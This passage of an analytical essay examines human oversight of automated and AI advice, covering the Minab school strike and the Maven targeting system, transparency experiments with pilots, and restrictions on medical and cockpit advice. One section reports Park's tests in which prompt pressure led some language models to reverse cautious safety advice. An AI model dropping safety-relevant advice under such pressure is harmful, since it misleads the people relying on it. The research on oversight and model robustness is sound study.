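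Suppose targeting software wrongly labels ten buildings as military. A reviewer who misses 10% of planted errors might be expected to miss one of them. If the reviewer misses six, because they saw the software's label before judging or because both used the same old photograph, the ratio of actual to expected misses is 6. A ratio of 1 would mean that the reviewer was an independent check. Armed forces could measure this ratio in exercises, where nobody would act on the planted errors.

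This concern became much more urgent on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war with Iran, when two Tomahawk missiles hit Shajarah Tayyebeh Elementary School and its grounds in Minab, Iran. Frankel's *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026) describes this as the deadliest reported strike of the war. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

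*Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) describes calls in July for the US military to publish its investigation. The military had still not done so by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026). The most detailed account of the findings is a Bloomberg investigation that cites officials involved in the review.

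*Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account, in which officials blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline therefore overstates the case against AI. Bloomberg also reported that Maven, a targeting system supplied by the software company Palantir, had recommended the school site as a target. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (Outlook India, 2026).

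In October the retired US general David Petraeus said he believed a human had made the final decision. He may well be right, but that would only establish who had formal authority. Whether that person had real authority depends on what they knew and whether they had a practical chance to check it.

The reported causes support different conclusions about AI. If the available images would have misled anyone, an analyst working without AI might have chosen the same target, and the main failure would be in the intelligence rather than the use of Maven. But if an analyst with a few hours to investigate would have noticed the school, the AI's recommendation may have replaced a check that could have saved many lives. Staff cuts would have made such a check less likely, as overload does in the economic model.

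The published accounts do not establish which of these explanations is right. To settle the question, we would need to know what the approving officer saw, how clearly the system showed the age of the images, and how long the officer had to review them, which investigators would have to disclose. Minab is therefore a plausible but unproven example of human approval without real authority. It also provides no evidence about triggers, because the reports do not describe control shifting during the operation.

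### Frameworks that do specify information

Some frameworks do address what the human knows. Even the ten-level scale does so to a limited extent, since levels 7, 8 and 9 differ in whether the machine reports its actions to the human. But these reports come after the action and describe only that action. A machine could meet the requirement for level 7 by reporting "target engaged" without mentioning that its image of the target was years old.

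Meaningful human control, an approach to autonomous systems in ethics and law, goes further and, in Longo's account, sets two conditions. Under "tracking", the system must respond to the relevant facts and to the reasons of the people responsible for it. Under "tracing", at least one of those people must be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. These conditions rule out a supervisor who can only press "approve", but they do not specify what information the screen should show.

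In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026) propose a military model that adjusts autonomy to the mission and its risks, with human checkpoints, transparent outputs and decision logs. These principles are useful but general. A log may help investigators after an accident without helping the operator prevent it, and a transparent output can show a confidence level but omit the age of the data behind it. The TNO pattern for naval vessels is more specific because it gives operators the machine's reasons and access to unfiltered data.

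Coactive design gives the most direct reply to the criticism. Matthew Johnson, a roboticist, and colleagues developed it for teams of people and robots. Designers break a job into small steps and ask who can do each one, who could help and what they would need from each other. From the answers, they derive three kinds of requirement:

- Observability means that each party can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge.
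- Predictability means that each can anticipate the other's actions well enough to plan around them.
- Directability means that each can influence what the other does.

For cruise control, observability would require the car to show which vehicle it is following. Predictability would require the driver to know that the car will speed up if it loses track of that vehicle. Directability would require an easy way to brake or correct the system. Together, these requirements would address most of the mismatches in Inagaki's table.

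Coactive design therefore shows that not all frameworks for sharing work between people and machines ignore information. It also suggests that designers would do better to establish what people need to know before deciding who will have authority.

Inagaki's analysis of engine failures during takeoff shows that who should decide depends partly on the display. Pilots should abort below a critical speed, called V1, and continue above it, so the message "Engine failure" can require either action, depending on the speed. Inagaki proved that the computer should have authority close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate. For pilots to keep authority throughout, the display would have to change, for example by showing "Go" or "Abort". In experiments, however, decisions were less accurate with improved displays than when authority shifted between pilot and computer.

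Coactive design has a more serious limitation under adverse conditions, because a machine can display its own assessment of the situation but not information it lacks. The cruise-control display works because the driver has a separate view of the road. If the screen shows the system following A while C is in front, the driver can see that something is wrong.

A remote operator may have no such view. If a drone's sensors miss an obstacle, the operator's display shows a clear path and the operator believes it. In Inagaki's notation the pair would match, because the machine's data and the operator's belief contain the same error. To detect this, designers would have to add a third term for what is actually there and give the operator a way to check it. That could be another type of sensor, an observer on the ground, or at least the time of the last reliable reading.

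A jammed link can also leave the operator unable to direct the machine when they most need to. Coactive design can help designers foresee this and plan what the machine should do alone, but it can't restore the operator's control.

The criticism is therefore convincing for frameworks that specify only levels, triggers and rights, but for coactive design and similar methods, the difficulty is meeting the requirements, especially in the short time a handover allows. The crew of Air France 447 lost control of the aircraft less than a minute after the autopilot disconnected. Designers who require a system to give the human more information have to consider how much a person can absorb in that time.

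## Whether telling the human more solves the problem

Showing more to a person who takes over with too little information does not always help. Engineers use the term transparency for displaying a machine's state, the reasons for its actions and its planned next actions. Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, reviewed a decade of research for the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory and recommended transparency, especially when control passes between human and machine. The laboratory then tested this advice on pilots and concluded that they were better off without the extra display.

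### Three layers

Designers often follow a model by Chen and colleagues, which *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) summarises as three layers. The first shows what the machine is doing and for what purpose. The second shows why it chose or recommended that action, and the third shows what it predicts will happen next.

In the remote-driving experiment with the faked battery failure, "returning to base" would belong to the first layer and "battery failed" to the second. The third layer might show how soon the robot would lose sight of its target.

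The layers roughly match the engineer Mica Endsley's three levels of situation awareness: perceiving what is there, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen. The Army laboratory tested its pilots on all three.

### The Army experiment

In *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025), 24 Army aviators did four jobs at once on a desktop simulator. They turned off warning lights, retuned a radio when they heard their callsign, kept a drifting circle on a target and pumped fuel between tanks. A computer could take over any job, but it did only about as well as a novice, or slightly better.

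Estimated workload triggered the shifts. The researchers had modelled all 192 combinations of tasks in advance, so the computer could look up the workload instead of measuring it from the pilot's body. When the estimate rose above an upper threshold, the computer picked the job whose automation would reduce the workload most. When it fell below a lower threshold, the computer picked a job to give back to the pilot.

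Each pilot did four ten-minute sessions, which combined two kinds of handover with two kinds of display:

- In a voluntary handover, a switch changed colour to suggest automating a job or taking it back, and the pilot decided.
- In a forced handover, the computer made the change itself. The pilot could neither refuse it nor start one.
- The transparent display had a side panel that showed the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds. It also let the pilot adjust, to some extent, how the automation made its decisions.
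- The opaque display left out this panel.

The "opaque" condition therefore hid much less than its name suggests. Pilots still saw all four jobs and the automation switches. They lacked the reason for each shift, which belongs mainly to the second layer, and a way to adjust the system. Because the panel combined information with an extra control, the experiment can't separate their effects.

Vogl and colleagues concluded that transparent displays raised workload, while opaque ones gave better comprehension and projection. They also concluded that voluntary handovers preserved comprehension and helped trust better match what the automation can do. They recommend opaque displays and voluntary handovers by default, with transparent displays used only in training, during quiet periods or when the pilot asks for them.

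Their own table of averages supports only part of this. The performance scores below are restored to their usual direction, so higher means better.

| | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating out of 100 | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
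| Radio score | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Comprehension, from 0 to 1 | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection, from 0 to 1 | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Gaze time on the fuel task while automated | 18.0% | 12.4% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

The pilots did not rate their workload significantly higher with the panel, either during the sessions or afterwards. A combined test of ten workload measures did find a difference between the displays (*p* = 0.002). But only two of the ten, multitasking and the warning lights, differed significantly on their own, and the averages for both were better with the panel. A possible explanation is that Vogl and colleagues reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant more workload, then later read them as ordinary scores.

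The table also contradicts the stated result for projection. Averaged over both kinds of handover, pilots scored 0.63 with the panel and 0.29 without it. The statistical function that distinguished the two displays agrees with the table, because it gave projection a negative weight and sessions without the panel scored higher on the function. Unless the table is mislabelled, the experiment gives no good reason to think the panel harmed multitasking or projection.

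Comprehension was worse with the panel, but mostly when handovers were forced. When pilots made the decision, comprehension differed little (0.85 against 0.82).

The case for voluntary handovers is stronger. They raised average comprehension from 0.64 to 0.84 and came with much better radio scores. Part of the comprehension gain may be due to memory, because one comprehension question was about which tasks the computer had recently taken over, and people who flip a switch themselves should recall that more easily. Pilots also did slightly worse with voluntary handovers on questions about the immediate situation, such as which lights were on.

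The finding about trust is based on where pilots looked, because their trust ratings did not differ significantly. After voluntary handovers, pilots spent less time watching the automated fuel task, which Vogl and colleagues interpret as better-calibrated trust. But the researchers had set the automation to score about 80%, so some checking was sensible. The drop in watching shows that pilots relied on the automation more, but not whether they relied on it the right amount.

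Twenty-four pilots are enough to detect large differences when each works under all four conditions, and these had flown an average of almost 2,600 hours. But they did not face motion, danger or a long mission. The computer also took its workload estimates from the scenario, so it never shifted control because a sensor had failed. The experiment therefore shows how busy pilots cope with an extra panel while the computer works normally, but not whether an explanation would help them take over from a computer that has lost its data.

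### Where fuller displays have helped

The best evidence for transparency comes from a series of experiments at the University of Western Australia. Participants choose which of two uncrewed vehicles to send on a mission, weighing travel time, fuel and the risk of discovery. A computer recommends one and is usually right.

A low-transparency display shows how much weight the computer gives each of these factors. The fuller display adds bar charts of how the computer scored each vehicle and marks every condition the computer considered, such as rain. If the computer overlooks the rain, the rain symbol is missing from the chart but still appears on the map.

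Tatasciore and colleagues pooled six of these experiments. With the fuller display, people accepted more of the correct recommendations, decided faster, reported less workload and trusted the computer more. They did not reject more of the wrong recommendations, and they became more inclined to agree with the computer in general.

This pattern makes transparency less useful under adverse conditions, when the computer is wrong more often. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, one of the group's experiments, found that people accepted 94% of correct recommendations with high transparency and 88% with medium transparency. If the computer is right in 80 of 100 missions, high transparency yields about five more good decisions than medium transparency. If jamming or bad data leaves the computer right in only 20, the same acceptance rates yield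 about one more, and the display does not help in the 80 missions where the computer is wrong.

The participants could have caught the computer's errors by comparing the chart with the map. A remote operator could not catch errors this way if the map came from the same faulty sensor. Urging people to check does not seem to help much either. In *Calibrating reliance on automated advice*, whenever participants' trust was inappropriate, they received a prompt to take their time and examine the display, but their decisions became no more accurate.

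Broader reviews of the research report mixed results. Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency brought large gains in accuracy and medium gains in speed. According to *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), simulations based on Chen's model improved performance and trust, but sometimes raised workload and slowed decisions. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, a systematic review, cites an earlier review of five experiments in which more transparency did not consistently improve performance.

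Most of these studies concern advice, and judging a recommendation is different from suddenly having to steer. *With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) is closer to a handover. Showing drivers what their automated car detected around it made them less likely to switch the automation off and did not delay their response when they had to take over. This is reassuring, but a display that solved the handover problem would ideally make that response faster or better.

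### Why the results differ

Spare attention probably explains part of the difference. The students choosing vehicles had one decision to make and sometimes 30 seconds or more to make it, while the Army pilots were doing four tasks at once. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that in earlier studies, transparency did not offset the harm from competing tasks or severe time pressure. An adaptive system is most likely to shift control under those conditions.

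It also matters whether the information is relevant to the operator's task. The vehicle display showed the evidence for the choice people were making, while the Army panel showed evidence about the trigger, which could help a pilot judge a proposed handover but not retune a radio.

Confidence estimates have a similar weakness. Pharmer and colleagues added them to a computer's advice on avoiding ship collisions and found no benefit. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), transparency improved accuracy in the vehicle task, but confidence information did not. A low confidence score may warn people to be careful without showing them what to check.

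The amount of information can matter less than its form. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) gave 142 students one of three versions of the vehicle display.

| Extra information | Time to a correct decision | Workload out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 seconds | 51.3 |
| Medium: final scores only | 19.9 seconds | 59.3 |
| High: scores and how the computer reached them | 15.7 seconds | 52.9 |

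The fullest display was faster and less tiring to use than the medium one. Gegoff and colleagues attribute this to its simple graphical symbols. The fullest display also saved people some arithmetic, because anyone who doubted a score on the medium display had to recalculate it from the map.

Designers can also convey information through touch, which leaves the eyes free. In *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026), people supervising ground and aerial vehicles rated their own awareness of hazards higher when the interface included cues they could feel than when it was purely visual, and their workload was no greater. Self-ratings are weaker evidence than correct answers about the situation.

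People can also save attention by learning much of what they need before the work begins. In the first of their two experiments, Pharmer and colleagues explained before the task which factors their collision-avoidance program used. Participants followed its advice more often than in an earlier study and steered more safely. But the program had also changed and now took account of navigation rules the participants had been taught, so they may have followed it more because its advice fitted those rules.

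During a task, a system can direct the operator's attention to whatever needs it. *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention between monitoring an autonomous fighter and their other work. The system improved performance and trust and reduced workload. Veyrié and colleagues follow a similar principle in CODA, which gives air traffic controllers only short, actionable reasons for its proposals.

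### Letting people ask for more

Vogl and colleagues recommend displaying explanations only on request, which seems a natural compromise. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this approach in two experiments with a total of 161 students. They expected people who chose to see the fuller display to study it more carefully.

Participants asked for the extra information on 41% of missions, and 33 of them never did. In the experiment that recorded perceived difficulty, they asked more often on missions they found harder. Raising the penalty for a mistake made no significant difference. Letting participants choose the display did not make their decisions more accurate than showing them either version all the time, and in one experiment it increased workload.

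The test was not decisive, because even the permanent full display did not significantly improve overall accuracy in these two experiments, although it did in the pooled results. There was therefore little benefit for the on-demand version to match.

But display on demand has a more basic problem in a handover, because people have to know they are missing something before they ask for it. Rouse's objection to letting only the human start a shift is similar. A driver who believes the cruise control has detected the car in front has no reason to open a panel and check.

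### Explanations as a cost

Margondai and Mouloua (2026), in *The Transparency Paradox in Explainable AI*, offer a mathematical theory of when explanations do harm. They suppose that each explanation makes people question their own judgment, which uses up working memory and weakens their sense of control. If *I* is the amount of information on a scale from 0 to 5, the average sense of control grows or shrinks at the rate

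*μ* = 0.10 − 0.05*I* − 0.01*I*²

per ten minutes or so. At *I* = 1 the rate is 0.04, so the sense of control grows by about 4% in that time. At *I* = 4 the rate is −0.26, and it shrinks by about 23%. The change from growth to decline comes at about *I* = 1.5. Someone whose sense of control falls too far stops working with the machine, and people with less working memory reach that point sooner.

Margondai and Mouloua then calculated the best policy, which is to give information while the person's sense of control is high and withhold it as that sense declines. In their simulations, this policy led to better decisions than giving the maximum amount of information or none.

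These results are theoretical and include no data from people. The simulated users followed the same equations that generated the predictions, so the close match between them checks only the mathematics. The formula for decision quality also assumes that quality first rises with information and then falls, and much of the case for giving people a moderate amount rests on that assumption. Margondai and Mouloua acknowledge that the theory needs testing and say experiments are under way.

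The idea that explanations take up attention is still plausible, and the slower decisions with Gegoff's medium display are consistent with it. Her fullest display is harder to explain this way, because it contained more information but required less effort. A single variable for the amount of information can't represent that difference.

### Enough information and the right information

Adding useful facts to a display can make a handover worse. Suppose an operator has ten seconds to take over a vehicle and needs four of them to act. If each item on the display takes two seconds to read, the operator can read three before acting. With four items in random order, the operator has a 75% chance of reaching the one that matters. With eight, the chance falls to 37.5%, even if the added items are all true and relevant. Putting the critical item first raises the chance to 100% in both cases.

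Designers have to know which information matters most before they can put it first, and that depends on the decision they are handing over. An operator steering a drone along a road hardly needs to know the age of a satellite image, but for an officer approving a strike it may be the most important fact on the screen. An account of the machine's reasoning could cover all three layers and still leave out the image's age.

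Designers can look for such facts by listing the decisions a person might have to take over from the machine and asking what would make a competent person choose differently in each case. They then need to test the display with cases where the machine is wrong, because a display that only makes people quicker to accept good advice will do well in any test where the advice is usually good.

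## Restricting what a machine may advise on

In the vehicle experiments, fuller displays helped people accept good advice but not reject bad advice. Another remedy is to have the machine give less advice. An advice restriction limits what a machine may advise on, what form its advice may take, or when it may give advice.

### Advice and action

A machine can be free to advise but unable to act, or the reverse. An airliner's collision-avoidance system, for example, can only advise, while an autopilot can fly the aircraft for hours without ever recommending that the crew divert to another airport.

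Approvals, vetoes and spending limits restrict what a machine may do. They keep formal authority with a person, but real authority can still pass to the machine. Park (2026), in *Behavioural feasible set*, notes that this can happen in companies when an AI system proposes the options and frames the trade-offs. Advice restrictions target this influence.

State commitments on nuclear weapons differ in scope. In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use them.

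Neither statement rules out software that recommends a launch. The American one comes closer because it covers the information that reaches the president, but the human in the loop could just relay the machine's recommendation. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning of attack, with little chance to check the recommendation.

### Four ways to restrict advice

Designers and regulators can restrict advice:

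- by subject, so that the machine does not advise on certain questions
- by form, so that it describes the situation without recommending an action
- by condition, so that it gives no advice when, for example, its data are poor or time is short
- by expected benefit, so that it abstains whenever its advice is unlikely to help.

Illinois's 2025 Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act restricts AI advice by subject. It prohibits AI from conducting therapy with clients. Therapists may use AI to generate treatment recommendations only if they review and approve them, but they may still use it for administrative work.

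Aviation regulators approach the same issue through a system's intended use. In a paper for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) suggests asking anyone who proposes an AI system what the system should not be used for. EASA offers this as a question for discussion and does not list forbidden subjects.

### Status displays and command displays

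A restriction on the form of advice usually allows a status display, such as a fuel gauge, but not a command display, such as a satellite navigator's instruction to turn left. People can follow a command quickly but may have little information to check it against. With a status display, they have to work out the response themselves, which takes time and skill.

Medical researchers make a similar distinction between information-driven and recommendation-driven support. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) designed both kinds for teams treating badly injured children, who may need a blood transfusion or brain surgery. One display brought together information about the patient, and the other also gave recommendations.

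Descriptions and recommendations can be hard to separate. Mastrianni and colleagues surveyed 19 physicians, most of whom wanted to see the probability that a patient would need a life-saving intervention. A 90% chance of needing a transfusion is formally a description, but most doctors would read it as a suggestion to give one.

EASA's levels of AI also draw only a rough line between information and advice:

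| Level | What the AI does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions |
| 1 | Supports people in gathering information, analysing it or deciding |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time |

Level 1 includes both a system that displays the weather and one that recommends a diversion. Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, describes splitting the level into 1A, assistance to humans, and 1B, cognitive assistance in decision-making. The levels classify systems so that regulators can ask for suitable evidence, and a high level does not mean a system is forbidden.

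EASA's AI rules are unfinished. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the agency published its first proposal in November 2025 and was still preparing responses to comments in September 2026. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

Ryan also describes FOR-DEC AI, a cockpit system that helps crews organise information, compare options and identify uncertainty. Its developer, Kairós Aeroespacial, says that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That describes a limit on the software's authority, but whether its advice is also limited depends on how it presents the comparison. A table that shows one option far ahead of the others is close to a recommendation.

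### Medical software in the United States

The most detailed restrictions on the form of advice apply to medical software. The 21st Century Cures Act exempts some software that advises health professionals from regulation as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration explains how it applies the exemption in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). To qualify, software must meet four criteria:

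1. It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the electrical trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works from medical information, such as test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA interprets the third criterion as allowing options but not directives. Software can qualify if it gives a doctor a ranked list of treatments for an irregular heartbeat, but normally does not qualify if it directs the doctor to one treatment. On the ten-level scale, this puts the boundary between level 3 (a few options) and level 4 (one recommendation).

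This boundary is a problem when only one treatment makes sense. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, critics accused the FDA of forcing developers to build artificial choice into their tools. The FDA responded in January 2026 that it does not intend to enforce its requirements when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software can now recommend a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and previous antibiotics.

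The exception is less secure than a change in the law would be. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has kept its interpretation of the statute and has not explained how developers should decide whether a single recommendation is "clinically appropriate". Developers therefore have to make that judgment first, and the FDA might later disagree.

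Time matters too. The FDA does not consider software for critical, time-sensitive decisions to meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. Several of its examples differ mainly in urgency:

| FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicts the risk of future cardiovascular events | Predicts the risk of an event in the next 24 hours |
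| Recommends care for chronic low back pain | Recommends care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimates the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or in hospital |

A company can still sell software in the right-hand column, such as an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. But because the doctor has no time to check the advice, the software has to meet the requirements for medical devices, which can include FDA review before sale.

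EASA applies similar reasoning to AI tools that aviation organisations use. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on its output in safety-related work without that check. This reasoning can also justify collision-avoidance commands. Pilots have almost no time to check them, so most of the checking has to happen before the system enters service.

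The FDA also argues that urgency increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions. It cites only one conference paper, from 2004, which is thin evidence for a rule that affects so much software. But urgency can leave a doctor too little time to review a recommendation properly, whether or not it makes them more trusting.

The FDA recommends that the software tell the professional about missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs. This works if the software can detect the problem and the professional has time to allow for it.

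### Alarms that wait

Aircraft alarms are the clearest examples of restriction by condition, such as the fire bell that stays silent until a departing aircraft reaches 400 feet. Inagaki adds that the delay can instead end a set time after V1, such as 25 seconds, and that the master warning lights also stay off. Some Boeing aircraft still display a written fire message during the delay, so the crew can learn about the fire without the noise.

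Silencing a cockpit fire bell counts as restricting advice because the bell does more than report a fire. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule on cockpit alerts, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), reserves warnings for conditions that require an immediate response. The bell therefore carries the advice to act now, though it does not specify the action, and that advice may be bad just after takeoff.

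The same rule requires designers to prevent alerts that are "inappropriate or unnecessary". The accompanying guidance, the FAA's *AC 25.1322-1*, gives three reasons to withhold an alert:

- The crew could cause a hazard by responding to it or being distracted by it.
- It would give them unnecessary information.
- The system can combine several resulting alerts into one at a higher level.

Designers also need to show, through analysis and tests, that withholding or delaying an alert does not harm safety.

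Aircraft systems also withhold explicit commands. In *inhibits on takeoff roll Boeing 737 NG*, a post on a pilots' forum, CaptainSandL writes that the aircraft's collision-avoidance system gives no "descend" commands below 1,100 feet and no commands at all below 1,000 feet. An order to descend could be dangerous that close to the ground. However, below 1,000 feet, pilots get no command even if another aircraft is on a collision course.

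Altitude is easy to measure, so a designer can write a simple rule based on it. A rule that withholds advice when data are bad is harder to write, because the machine must first detect the bad data. Such a rule might have kept the flight director's crossbars off after Air France 447 lost reliable airspeed readings, but only if the computer had not treated the readings as valid again too soon.

### Abstaining case by case

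A machine could also decide separately in each case whether its advice is likely to help. Suppose that a person has to choose between two options and would be right with probability *h* without advice. The machine is right with probability *m*, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the person switches to the machine's answer with probability *s*. Advice then changes the chance of a correct decision by

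*s*[*m*(1 − *h*) − *h*(1 − *m*)] = *s*(*m* − *h*)

The first term inside the brackets covers cases where the machine can correct the person's mistake, and the second covers cases where it can mislead them. Advice helps only if the machine is more likely to be right than the person.

If the machine is right 80% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and the person switches to the machine's answer in half of their disagreements, advice raises the person's accuracy by five percentage points. If jamming reduces the machine's accuracy to 60% and the person switches just as often, advice lowers the person's accuracy by five points, and the machine should abstain. It should also abstain if the gain is too small to justify the interruption.

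This result changes if people can tell good advice from bad. If they accepted 60% of the machine's corrections but only 20% of its misleading suggestions, even the jammed machine would raise their accuracy by about five points. But the fuller displays in the vehicle experiments did not give people this ability.

The FAA's ban on unnecessary alerts has a similar aim, but designers can meet it with fixed rules for each phase of flight. Abstaining case by case requires estimates of both the machine's accuracy and the person's. The estimate of the machine's accuracy has the same weakness as a trigger that relies on a failed sensor.

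### Steering without recommending

A machine can comply with an advice restriction and still steer the decision, most obviously by ranking the options. The FDA allows prioritised lists, but a doctor who has time to read only the first line effectively gets a single recommendation. Listing the options alphabetically would remove this influence, but it would also remove information about which treatment suits the patient best, and it would not restore options that the software had left out.

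The FDA's approach is to let the doctor inspect the ranking. In its example of software that ranks cancer drugs, the doctor can see the basis for the ranking and which studies most closely match the patient. This is a sensible compromise when the doctor has time to review that information.

The lack of an alarm can also influence people. Suppose 10% of patients on a ward have a dangerous infection, and the software raises an alarm for 90% of the infected patients and 5% of the others. A patient without an alarm has only about a 1.2% chance of being infected, so a nurse can reasonably find the lack of an alarm reassuring.

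Now suppose the software abstains and shows nothing for some patients because their records are incomplete. If incomplete records are equally common among infected and uninfected patients, these patients still have a 10% chance of infection, but on the screen they look the same as those the software has checked and not flagged. A nurse who assumes that no alert means low risk will underestimate their risk more than eightfold. The FDA describes failing to act because nothing prompted you to as an error of omission. Displaying "not assessed" next to these patients' names would remove the ambiguity.

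Banning a machine from giving certain advice does not always stop it from implying that advice. For example, a state might let software advise a president to wait after a nuclear warning, but never to launch. If the software usually advises waiting when a warning looks false, its silence suggests that the attack is real, which can imply the banned recommendation to launch.

People can also work out a forbidden answer from permitted ones. Suppose software may not recommend whether to abort a takeoff. If it shows that the aircraft needs 1,100 metres to stop and has 900 metres of runway left, the pilots know they should not try to stop. Preventing that inference would mean hiding one of the distances, both of which are useful.

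Restricting the advice to the two distances works well if the designers wanted pilots to consider the evidence themselves. It does not keep the machine's errors out of the decision, if that was their aim, because a wrong stopping distance can mislead pilots as badly as a wrong command.

### When a restriction removes good advice

Any restriction broad enough to stop harmful advice will probably stop some sound advice too. Suppose 20 out of 1,000 recommendations are harmful, and a filter blocks 80% of the harmful ones and 5% of the sound ones. It would stop 16 harmful recommendations and 49 sound ones. The filter is worthwhile only if the average harmful recommendation does more than about three times as much damage as the average sound one does good.

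Park argues that companies face this trade-off when they buy commercial language models. Vendors use alignment training to make a model follow values such as safety and honesty. Park treats this training as a limit on how far a customer can move the model's recommendations from their default by changing the prompt. A tighter limit makes harmful recommendations harder to obtain but also narrows the range of legitimate ones.

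Suppose that a model chooses the cautious option with probability *p* when the wording is neutral. Park measures changes with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. To make the model favour the other option, a prompt must shift its behaviour by at least

−½ ln[4*p*(1 − *p*)]

This is 0.51 when *p* is 0.9, 1.61 when *p* is 0.99 and 2.76 when *p* is 0.999. If training limits the shift to 1, prompting might reverse the first default but not the other two.

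Nobody outside the vendor can observe the permitted shift directly, so Park tested how models behaved in 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination in a food factory was below the legal limit but rising, and the model had to recommend either continuing production while monitoring the levels or halting to find the source. Park then added pressure from shareholders, competitors or a financial crisis. The last column below includes only dilemmas in which the model chose the cautious option at least half the time before Park added the pressure.

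| Model | Dilemmas where it favoured caution | Recommendations reversed under pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Llama before alignment training | 10 of 20 | 66.7% |
| Llama after alignment training | 19 of 20 | 8.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 20 of 20 | 25.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20 of 20 | 1.7% |

The two versions of Llama, a model from Meta, are the best evidence that training causes the rigidity, because they share an architecture. GPT and Claude, the two commercial models, never reversed their advice on physical safety or honesty, but in dilemmas about the welfare of third parties, GPT reversed its advice in 78% of cases and Claude in 11%.

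These results show that training made the models' advice harder to change, but they do not show that it removed good advice. Park considers both options in each dilemma defensible and does not establish which is better. A financial crisis does not make contaminated food safer, so a model that still recommends halting production may be right.

The untrained Llama is also a poor standard for useful flexibility. In the dilemmas where it favoured caution, it chose the cautious option only 58% of the time on average, so a small change was enough to reverse its preference. It may have had no firm basis for either answer. All four models were small, and newer ones may behave differently.

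In Park's hypothetical example, the law requires a hospital to allocate scarce treatment by clinical criteria, but the vendor has trained the model to avoid anything that resembles discrimination. The model could then fail to provide a recommendation that is lawful and medically sound.

Restrictions can also replace one bias with another. Park asked the two versions of Llama to rank the interests of five groups in business decisions. Before training, the model put shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. After training, it put shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. A company that adopts the trained model also adopts these priorities, perhaps without knowing it.

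### Who can lift a restriction

In an emergency, someone may need advice that a restriction blocks. The simplest solution is a restriction that ends automatically. For example, a fire bell silenced below 400 feet can ring once the aircraft passes that height, without anyone authorising it.

The crew controls other cockpit restrictions. For example, pilots may want to silence terrain alerts when they are deliberately flying low. Garmin's *Inhibiting FLTA Alerts*, part of a cockpit manual, explains that the display then shows "TER/OBST INHIB". The crew keeps some protection on certain approaches, where the system can still show a separate "LOW ALT" message if the aircraft is at least 164 feet below the prescribed altitude at a set point.

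Pilots may misuse this freedom. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes an FAA notice about the danger of silencing terrain warnings, which pilots often do because the warnings have become a nuisance. If the weather then worsens and the pilots lose track of their position, they can fly into the ground.

The FAA's rules partly address this risk. When a faulty alarm interferes with flying, the crew must be able to suppress its attention-getting part, such as the sound. Designers must place the control where nobody will use it by accident or reflex, and the cockpit must clearly show that the alert is off. Pulling a circuit breaker is not an acceptable primary way to suppress an alert.

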